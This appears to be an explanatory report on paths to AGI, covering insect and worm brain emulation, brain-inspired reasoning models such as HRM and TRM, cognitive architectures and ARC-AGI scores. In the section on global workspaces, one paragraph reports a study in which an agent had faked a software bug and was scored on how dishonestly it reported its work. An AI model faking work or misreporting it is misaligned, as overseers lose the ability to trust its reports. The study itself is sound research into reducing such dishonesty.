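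Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent were correct. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a particular type of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, and for most types the answer was no. The model predicted yes for 11 types, of which 10 were right, and no for 95, of which 91 were right. That is 95 per cent correct, but predicting no every time would have been 87 per cent correct. On the other 58 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

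Most of the predictions were also about whether something would happen, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate. They chose feeding and grooming partly because earlier experiments had identified the inputs and outputs. Even so, 84 per cent is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that the wiring determines much of what happens in a simple reflex.

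Some of the errors have plausible explanations. Many real neurons fire without input, but neurons in the model never do. Activating an inhibitory neuron on its own therefore has no effect in the model, because there is no activity to suppress. This may explain why the model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which an experiment suggested relies on *neuropeptides*, small proteins that can spread beyond a synapse and change how other neurons behave.

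The model leaves out neuropeptides that act over long distances, the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, internal states such as hunger, and *gap junctions*, which carry current directly between cells. Its connection strengths also never change, so it can't learn. This omission matters most for AGI. A human emulation with fixed connections might answer questions about its past, but it couldn't remember a new colleague's name for long or learn a new profession.

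### Bodies and the word "emulation"

Shiu and colleagues' model has no body, so they judged feeding by the firing of MN9 and compared it with what real flies did. Other researchers have built detailed simulated bodies, but have mostly controlled them by other means. Zanichelli and colleagues describe NeuroMechFly, which has 65 body segments and can walk, groom and follow a smell around obstacles. In one task it used a model of the visual system, based on real wiring, to follow another fly. Vaxenburg and colleagues' simulated fly walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network trained to imitate recordings of real flies.

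If an ordinary network can learn to walk like a fly, a lifelike video is weak evidence that a brain model is correct. Connecting Shiu and colleagues' model to a body raises another problem, because FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries signals from the brain to the legs. A programmer would have to supply a substitute, and that substitute might generate much of the walking. Researchers have since released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons, which should make a fairer test possible.

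Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, use Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between a *simulation*, which only has to match a system's outputs, and an *emulation*, which must produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report having no memory of it.

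By that standard, the fly model is between the two. It has real wiring and covers about nine-tenths of the brain's neurons, but it represents each neuron as a single point with no internal structure, and it doesn't learn or simulate chemical signalling realistically. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all of them. The fly model is a working model of some of the fly's reflexes, so calling it an emulation or an "upload" would be misleading.

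### The roundworm

Nobody has yet fully emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons by the usual count and researchers have had a map of them since 1986. They spent about 15 years making the map, much of that time tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. It was a composite of several worms and contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions.

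The main reason is that a wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes over time. If two neurons excite each other and each passes on 90 per cent of the activity it receives, about 35 per cent is left after ten exchanges (0.9¹⁰). If each passes on 110 per cent, the map is the same, but the activity grows to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

The worm is also harder to model than its size suggests. Many of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of firing, so the simple rule in the fly model doesn't suit them. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated the worm's neurons and recorded how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the map, partly because of chemicals acting outside the synapses. As many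 as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also vary between worms of the same age and sex.

The missing numbers are hard to measure. To record precisely how one neuron responds, researchers usually have to cut the worm open and hold it still, and they can study only a few cells at a time. Imaging can follow about 150 neurons in a moving worm, but it takes fewer than two pictures a second, which is too slow for rapid signals.

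OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, therefore had to estimate many values from other species. Its worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the body sends no sensory feedback to the nervous system. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds this feedback and zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. It represents 136 neurons in great detail, but its makers checked only five of them individually against direct recordings. They chose synapse properties that made the network's activity look realistic, and many other combinations might have worked equally well.

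Another approach is to ignore the biology and train a neural network to predict the recorded activity. Simeon and colleagues tried this with recordings from 284 worms. Their networks made useful predictions for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting 180 time steps ahead (about two minutes) instead of 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms if the trend in their results continued. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terminology, such a network would still be a simulation.

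The fly model and the worm projects have different standards for success, so the fly model doesn't make the worm an exception. Shiu and colleagues predicted whether certain neurons would respond, while the worm projects tried to reproduce an animal that moves around and reacts to its surroundings. Nobody has done that with a fly's brain either. The worm projects do show that having few neurons doesn't make a brain easy to emulate if the necessary measurements are missing.

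In 2023 researchers proposed getting those measurements by stimulating every neuron in the worm and recording the effect on all the others, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If it worked, researchers could remove one feature of the model at a time to see which ones the worm's behaviour depended on. This is probably the cheapest way to find out how much detail an emulation needs, although emulating a worm may require different details from emulating a mammal.

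### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest dense map of mouse brain, from the MICrONS project, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as a fly's brain. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, people fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 identified cells.

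Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original roundworm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Multiplying $100 by the number of neurons in a mouse or human brain would probably underestimate the cost of mapping it, because mouse and human neurons are bigger and more complicated.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron | Raw images at 10-nanometre resolution |
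|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | about 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | about 1 million terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |

A large international project could afford a mouse map at this price, but not a human one. The cost per neuron would have to fall almost a thousandfold, to about 12 cents, for a human map to cost $10 billion. Compression can shrink the images by up to 128 times, which would help with storage but not with slicing and scanning. Better AI tracing is already making proofreading cheaper.

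Computing is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would need around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One leading AI chip is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to seven chips. If a human brain needs as much computing and memory per neuron as a mouse brain, it would need 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's main range, and its memory would fill roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. The largest AI data centres have far more chips than that. Moving signals between the chips quickly enough would be the harder problem. Simulating neurons in more detail would raise all these figures, possibly by a lot.

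The greatest difficulty is probably recording how neurons behave in a living brain. Researchers can slice and scan dead tissue for as long as they like, but they must record a living brain without destroying it. They have recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly one per cent of its brain, and far fewer in people. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. For a human emulation, researchers would have to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn how to do this in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure all three, and then apply the method to mammals. The method may not transfer well to types of neuron that small animals don't have.

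### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Emulation has a history of overconfident forecasts. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in a 2009 talk he said his field could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which Markram had proposed, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims. After a review, the project put more effort into databases and computing tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023 without a working model of a human brain.

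Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex. The simulated neurons were far more detailed than those in the fly model. The team had no complete map of the tissue, so it measured a sample of cells and used statistical rules to fill in the rest of the connections. The simulation therefore represented a typical piece of cortex rather than the wiring of any particular rat.

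Markram's forecast failed mainly because computers improved much faster than the supply of biological data. That is a good reason to distrust predictions that count only neurons and FLOP/s, but it is weaker evidence against emulation itself, since neither project ever had a scanned brain to copy. FlyWire got the map first and then simulated it with very simple model neurons, which led to testable predictions within a few years.

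### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the lists of a conference on computational neuroscience. One question asked by which year someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident. The medians were:

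| Species | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are approximate because respondents had to choose from a fixed list, which went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Only 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of those who started the survey didn't finish it. The invitation didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part, but the sample could still be unusual in other ways.

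The respondents also disagreed about the science. About 70 per cent thought that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths, which is encouraging for brain scanning. But a majority said that a scan would need to measure the types and locations of individual molecules to read out a memory in at least some cases, and electron microscopes capture very little of this information. The median respondent put the chance that a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation at 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded its cells while the animal was alive.

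The median estimate for emulating a human brain is 2125, which is 78 years later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two groups answered different questions, but emulation looks unlikely to reach AGI first. It could still arrive if the other routes failed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so much more funding might bring the date forward considerably.

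The survey's definition is also stricter than AGI requires. If an emulation had lost most of its donor's memories but could still reason, talk and learn a trade, it would not meet the definition, because its behaviour would differ from the donor's.

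## Neuroscience as a source of algorithms: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Engineers can also learn from the brain without copying it. In a 2017 review, Demis Hassabis and colleagues argued that neuroscience can inspire new algorithms and support existing ones, because a method that the brain also uses is a better candidate for a part of general intelligence. In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues called for a larger research programme, which they named *NeuroAI*. They thought AI mostly lacked abilities that people share with other animals, such as coping with an unpredictable physical world. They proposed building artificial animals and testing whether these behave like real ones, such as whether an artificial beaver can build a dam.

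### Two older examples

Convolutional networks are the usual example of an idea successfully borrowed from the brain. In the visual cortex, Hubel and Wiesel found *simple cells*, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, and *complex cells*, which respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell, so it could recognise a shape even if the shape moved. Networks of this type became far more useful once LeCun and others trained them with *backpropagation*, the error-correcting method that also trains language models. That method came from mathematics rather than from observing neurons.

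*Temporal-difference learning* went in the other direction. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, drawing partly on psychologists' experiments with animals but not on recordings of neurons. The program learns to predict reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. In the simplest version, its error is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received and V is the reward it expects from then on. Suppose a light always comes before a sip of juice worth 1. At first the light means nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light produces the error instead, because it is an unexpected sign of juice, and the juice produces none (1 + 0 − 1). If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal this error. The neurons fire at unexpected juice,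 later fire at the signal instead, and go quiet when expected juice fails to arrive.

This was a great success for neuroscience and the kind of support that Hassabis and colleagues had in mind, but engineers already had the algorithm.

### Fast and slow modules

A more recent system drew explicitly on the brain, and other researchers have since taken it apart. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from three observations about the brain. It processes information in a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine its first attempt. Their model (HRM) therefore has two small networks, a fast module for detailed work and a slow module for planning. Their internal states, z_L and z_H, change according to

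z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step, and z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) at every T-th step,

where x is the puzzle. The fast module works for a few steps under a fixed plan, then the slow module revises the plan and the fast module starts again. Networks that loop often settle into a fixed state too early, after which extra steps achieve nothing, and the revisions are supposed to prevent that.

An outer loop feeds both modules' final states back in for up to 16 rounds, and training compares the model's answer with the correct one after each round. Each module has four layers, and a round contains six module updates, so the model can behave like a network with 384 layers (4 × 6 × 16).

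HRM has 27 million connection strengths; GPT-3 has about 6,500 times as many. Wang and colleagues trained HRM from scratch on about 1,000 examples and reported a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. HRM also solved difficult Sudokus and mazes on which the language models the team tested scored zero.

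They then compared the trained model with a mouse's brain, using a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. Activity that varies evenly over ten directions, for example, scores 10. The slow module scored about 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of 3.0, compared with about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. The two modules scored almost the same before training, so the model had learned the difference.

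Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The slow module's state may also differ from one Sudoku to the next simply because it stores the current answer, which would not require the model to resemble a mouse brain.

### Replacing the brain-inspired part

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked the claim on hidden puzzles that are not available online. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32 per cent on 100 hidden puzzles from the first version of the test and 2 per cent on the harder second version. It had scored about 41 per cent on the first version's public puzzles. Some drop is normal because the public and hidden sets are not exactly equal in difficulty, and this one was at the high end of normal. A model that had merely overfitted the public puzzles might have dropped to 10 per cent or less.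 ARC Prize thought 32 per cent was impressive for such a small model.

Its researchers then did an *ablation*, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much it matters. They replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary *transformer*, the standard design behind language models, with the same number of connections. They kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without being tuned for the task. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

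The outer loop improved accuracy much more than the hierarchy did. According to the summary of the results in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), training with the loop raised accuracy from 19 to 39 per cent, whereas the hierarchy raised it from 35.7 to 39.0. The benefit came mostly from using the loop in training. A model trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time still beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points.

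ARC Prize also found a serious limit on how general HRM is. When the model answers a puzzle, it receives only the test grid and an identity number for the puzzle, without the worked examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. Training uses only the worked examples and never the test answers, so this is legitimate, but HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples. When ARC Prize trained it only on the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, it still scored 31 per cent, so most of its ability came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from general puzzle-solving skill.

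### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, dropped the biological argument. She thought the slow module's state was just the current answer and the fast module's state was working notes. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. It updates its notes six times, then updates its answer, and repeats. With 7 million connections, it scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with HRM's 40.3 and 5.0. The work won first place in the competition's paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

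She also put some of HRM's features back to see what would happen on difficult Sudokus:

| Version | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4 |
| TRM with separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4 |
| TRM with seven stored states instead of two | 77.6 |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

The training shortcut is the most informative row in the table. Ordinary training of a looping network traces the error back through every step, which requires storing them all, and brains probably don't do that. HRM traces it through only the last update of each module, which Wang and colleagues considered more biologically plausible. Jolicoeur-Martineau traced it through a whole cycle of seven updates and gained 31 points. These comparisons cover only Sudoku, and some of her choices didn't help on other tasks. Removing the component that transformers use to relate distant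 parts of the input improved results on Sudoku but cut the ARC-AGI-1 score to 29.6 per cent.

TRM has much the same limits as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy falls to zero without the correct puzzle number. TRM also needs more computation than its small size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same connections reduces their number but not the amount of computation. One answer from TRM can involve the equivalent of 672 layers (42 in each of 16 rounds), and on ARC-AGI the model answers about a thousand transformed versions of each puzzle, then combines the answers by voting.

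*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) mentions later analyses suggesting that HRM's gains came largely from recurrence, or looping, rather than hierarchy. Recurrence was one of the three features that Wang and colleagues took from the brain, but engineers had used it for decades. ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already combined a refinement loop with a way of deciding when to stop. The new idea from neuroscience was the division into fast and slow modules, and it contributed little. Inspiration from the brain explains why researchers tried a design, but they have to test it without the brain-like part to find out why it works.

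### Byrnes's case for a short route

HRM borrowed a few features from neuroscience and trained them by ordinary methods, so its history provides little evidence about a more ambitious idea. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, argues that the brain uses a different learning algorithm from language models, and that someone who found it could build AGI directly. He divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex and makes up well over 90 per cent of the brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge and learns everything during life. The second, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and directs what the first part learns.

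If this is right, researchers only have to find the procedure by which the brain learns, not understand everything an adult brain knows. That procedure would be much smaller than the knowledge it produces, just as the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the trained model. Byrnes expects such an algorithm to need far less computing than current systems, so the time between a first promising program and AGI could be short.

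The size of the genome gives this some support. Three billion letters of DNA, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to list 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, so the genes must contain compact rules. But those rules could be for growing useful circuits as well as for learning, and Zador has used the same limit to argue that much of an animal's ability is innate. If he is right, engineers would have to discover many evolved circuits rather than one algorithm.

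Even a compact algorithm may be very hard to find by studying brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple chip from the 1970s, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a complete wiring map and could record all 3,510 transistors. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game. A neuroscientist might have concluded that one of these was specific to Donkey Kong, but it performed a basic operation that was not specific to that game. Other methods found many patterns in the activity but didn't reveal how the chip fetches and carries out instructions, a process engineers already understand.

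A chip differs from a brain in relevant ways, since it doesn't learn and one broken transistor can stop it completely, whereas a brain survives the loss of many cells. Byrnes is also looking for a learning rule, which may be easier to recognise than a finished computation. Still, the study shows that complete data is not enough without a good hypothesis. Dopamine recordings became much easier to interpret because computer scientists had already written an equation that fitted them. Byrnes has a reasonable case that a learning algorithm exists and is fairly compact, but a much weaker case that anybody will find it soon.

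### A workspace nobody designed

Neuroscientists' theories have lately also been useful as a guide to what might be inside a language model. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately and without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, which nobody had designed to have one.

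They calculated how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of saying each word, now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them, for each word, a direction in the activity that represented a readiness to say it. They could then read off which words were active, or swap one for another.

In one test, researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" was active inside the model, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps redirected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer 70 per cent of the time. The same swap could also affect several tasks, as when replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

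Routine processing didn't depend on these words. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The word directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Suppressing the most active ones barely affected simple classification but, at full strength, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero.

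The model only partly resembles the brain. Gurnee and colleagues note that it has no clearly separate specialised processors, and that information passes through its layers once for each token instead of circulating in loops. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, discuss further differences in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. About 25 word directions can be active at once, compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, although many of the words overlap in meaning. Dehaene and Naccache still regard the result as a landmark and think the theory has plainly helped to explain how language models work, though they have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

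Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on a different model. His commentary explains them without neuroscience. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out the steps has to keep the 7 somewhere, and storing such results in a common format is efficient if many parts of the network use them. He gives no firm opinion on whether this amounts to a global workspace. He also points out that the method shows what a model is storing but reveals little about how the model computed it, which is a milder version of the difficulty Jonas and Kording had with their chip.

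The workspace idea has also led to a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked. They tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Suppressing the ethical words inside the model raised the score to 0.22. Nanda thinks other theories could have suggested the same method. The method changes how a model behaves rather than adding to the tasks it can do, so it isn't a step towards AGI in the way a better learning algorithm would be.

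At present, neuroscience seems more useful for interpreting large neural networks than for designing them. HRM is only one system, and a single good idea from the brain can matter for decades, as the one behind convolutional networks has. But if training can produce something like a workspace on its own, engineers may not need to find every such structure in the brain first. Unless someone finds the algorithm Byrnes describes, neuroscience is more useful as a contribution to the neural-network route than as a separate chance at AGI.

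## Cognitive science: cognitive architectures and the ARC tests

Cognitive scientists offer engineers a list of what a mind must be able to do and hypotheses about how its parts fit together. Allen Newell, who had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Herbert Simon, drew up such a list in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. It included responding in real time, using a vast amount of knowledge, learning from experience and using language. Psychologists had mostly written a separate theory for each ability, but Newell wanted a single program that did all of these things with the same mechanisms.

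### Soar and ACT-R

*Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates the first version of the cognitive architecture Soar to 1982, when Newell built it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar uses the same memory systems and the same way of making decisions for every task, and only its knowledge changes.

Suppose a Soar program has a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a tap, and must measure out 4 litres. The large jug currently holds 2 litres and the small one is full. Soar then works as follows:

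1. *Working memory* holds the situation as a network of labelled links, such as "large jug, contents, 2 litres".
2. Every rule that matches the situation fires at once. As *Score* (2023) explains, rules can only add information and suggest *operators*, the actions that change the situation. Here they suggest emptying either jug, filling the large one, or pouring the small one into it.
3. Soar tries to choose one operator. If its rules rank one above the rest, Soar applies it and the cycle starts again.
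4. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It creates a *substate*, a new workspace for solving just this problem, where it can plan, search its memory or try out each option in imagination. It finds that emptying the small jug works. It can then pour the 2 litres into the small jug, refill the large one and top up the small one with 1 litre, which leaves 4.
5. Soar turns this reasoning into a new rule, which says to empty the small jug when the goal and the amounts are the same. This step is called *chunking*. The next time the situation comes up, the rule fires and there is no impasse.

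ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, also runs on rules but follows human limits more closely. Soar's working memory can hold any number of items, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). ACT-R's modules communicate through small buffers, and *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) notes that ACT-R's designers linked each buffer to a particular part of the brain. Only one rule fires at a time, and each firing takes about 50 milliseconds. A task that needs four rules and a 300-millisecond memory search should therefore take half a second, which psychologists can test by timing people on the task.

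Both systems were useful, but the programs built with them could not do each other's tasks. In a 1997 American military exercise, simulated pilots built on Soar flew hundreds of missions using more than 5,000 rules. Anderson's group used its theory to build algebra tutors that followed a pupil's reasoning step by step, and American schools adopted them widely.

Neither became general, most likely because people had to supply most of the knowledge, which is also what stopped Cyc. Chunking makes a program faster at things it could already work out. In the jug puzzle, somebody has to tell Soar what pouring does before it can learn anything about pouring. Later versions added learning from reward and an *episodic memory*, which *Xapagy* (2011) describes as a series of snapshots of working memory. However, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* says that Soar still has no automatic way to fill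 its store of general facts.

### The same parts in language-model agents

A language model makes up for much of that missing knowledge, and developers have since added components like Soar's to it. Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues described the correspondence in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). The text in the model's context window serves as working memory, logs of earlier attempts as episodic memory, and stored documents as memory for facts. Many agents also have a decision cycle in which the model proposes several actions, compares them and carries one out.

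Some language-model agents have a counterpart to chunking. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the building game Minecraft, used GPT-4 to write a short program for each new skill. It saved the programs that worked and reused them in later tasks. The important difference from Soar is that GPT-4 could generate something sensible in situations nobody had written a rule for.

Other researchers use language models to supply Soar itself with knowledge. *NL2GenSym* (2025) presents a system in which a language model turns plain-language task descriptions into Soar rules, with the water-jug puzzle as a test case. Either way, the architecture organises knowledge that came from a neural network, so it improves the neural-network route more than it adds a separate one.

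### What people bring to a new task

In 2017 Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman published *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which gave a more specific list of what neural networks lacked. They argued that people learn quickly because they build *causal models*, which represent how something works and let people work out what would happen if it were different. Children also begin with some *intuitive physics* (a ball continues to exist when it rolls behind a sofa) and *intuitive psychology* (someone reaching for a cup probably wants it). *Compositionality* lets people make new ideas out of familiar parts. Somebody who knows what a wheel, a board and a motor do can understand a motorised skateboard at first sight.

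One of their examples was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. DeepMind's network played for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player with two hours of practice. A person could also switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

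Lake and colleagues thought a machine might learn some of these abilities instead of having engineers build them in by hand, as long as it had them before it started the new task. This makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, since a large network that succeeds may have learned the abilities without anyone noticing.

### From core knowledge to ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, turned a similar idea into a test. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke had argued that infants are born with *core knowledge*, a few basic systems for thinking about objects, agents, numbers and space. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A high score at chess may only reflect a great deal of practice, so he wanted problems that were new to everybody and required only core knowledge.

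The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style:

| Example | Shapes in the first grid | Shape left in the second grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A red square of 4 cells on the left, a green line of 2 on the right | The red square |
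| 2 | A red line of 2 cells on the left, a green shape of 5 on the right | The green shape |
| 3 | A red square of 4 cells, two separate green shapes of 3 each | The red square |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep whatever is red, on the left, square or largest. The second example rules out the first three, but "keep the largest shape" and "keep the colour that covers the most cells" both still fit. In the third example, red stays even though it covers only four cells and green covers six, so the rule must be to keep the largest single shape. If the test grid has a yellow shape of five cells and two blue shapes of four cells each, the answer is the yellow one.

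Most people would find this easy because they see touching cells of one colour as a single object. A program that only counts colours doesn't group cells that way. Real ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are harder, and LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that the average person solved about 64 per cent of those in the public evaluation set.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its rules combine more steps. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about five minutes for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. More than 400 people took part in trials to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

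ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven controls. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both how the game works and what counts as winning. The games can include objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that pursue goals, but no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys.

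Solving a level isn't enough for full marks. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the AI takes a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the person. Taking twice as many actions earns 25 per cent, and later levels count for more.

### The scores

| Test | Date | System | Score (per cent) | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20 | Private puzzles |
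| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | Not stated |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7 | Semi-private puzzles, $10,000 limit |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | Not stated |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24 | Private puzzles |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2 | Not stated |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | Not stated |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | Official setup |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | Official setup |
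| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Official setup |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard harness |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter harness |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100 | Not stated |

The most recent figures come from ARC Prize's results list. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what information the model keeps from one move to the next.

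ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI, which has an interest in a low figure, estimated from the game records in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored only 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. By that standard, Astra was already ahead of the average person at 62.7 per cent.

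A model can do well on the puzzles but badly on the games. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 and 81.7 per cent on the first two tests but only 2.55 per cent on the third. This suggests that exploring an unfamiliar world is a different skill from inferring a rule from finished examples, although the harness may account for some of the gap.

### Where the gains came from

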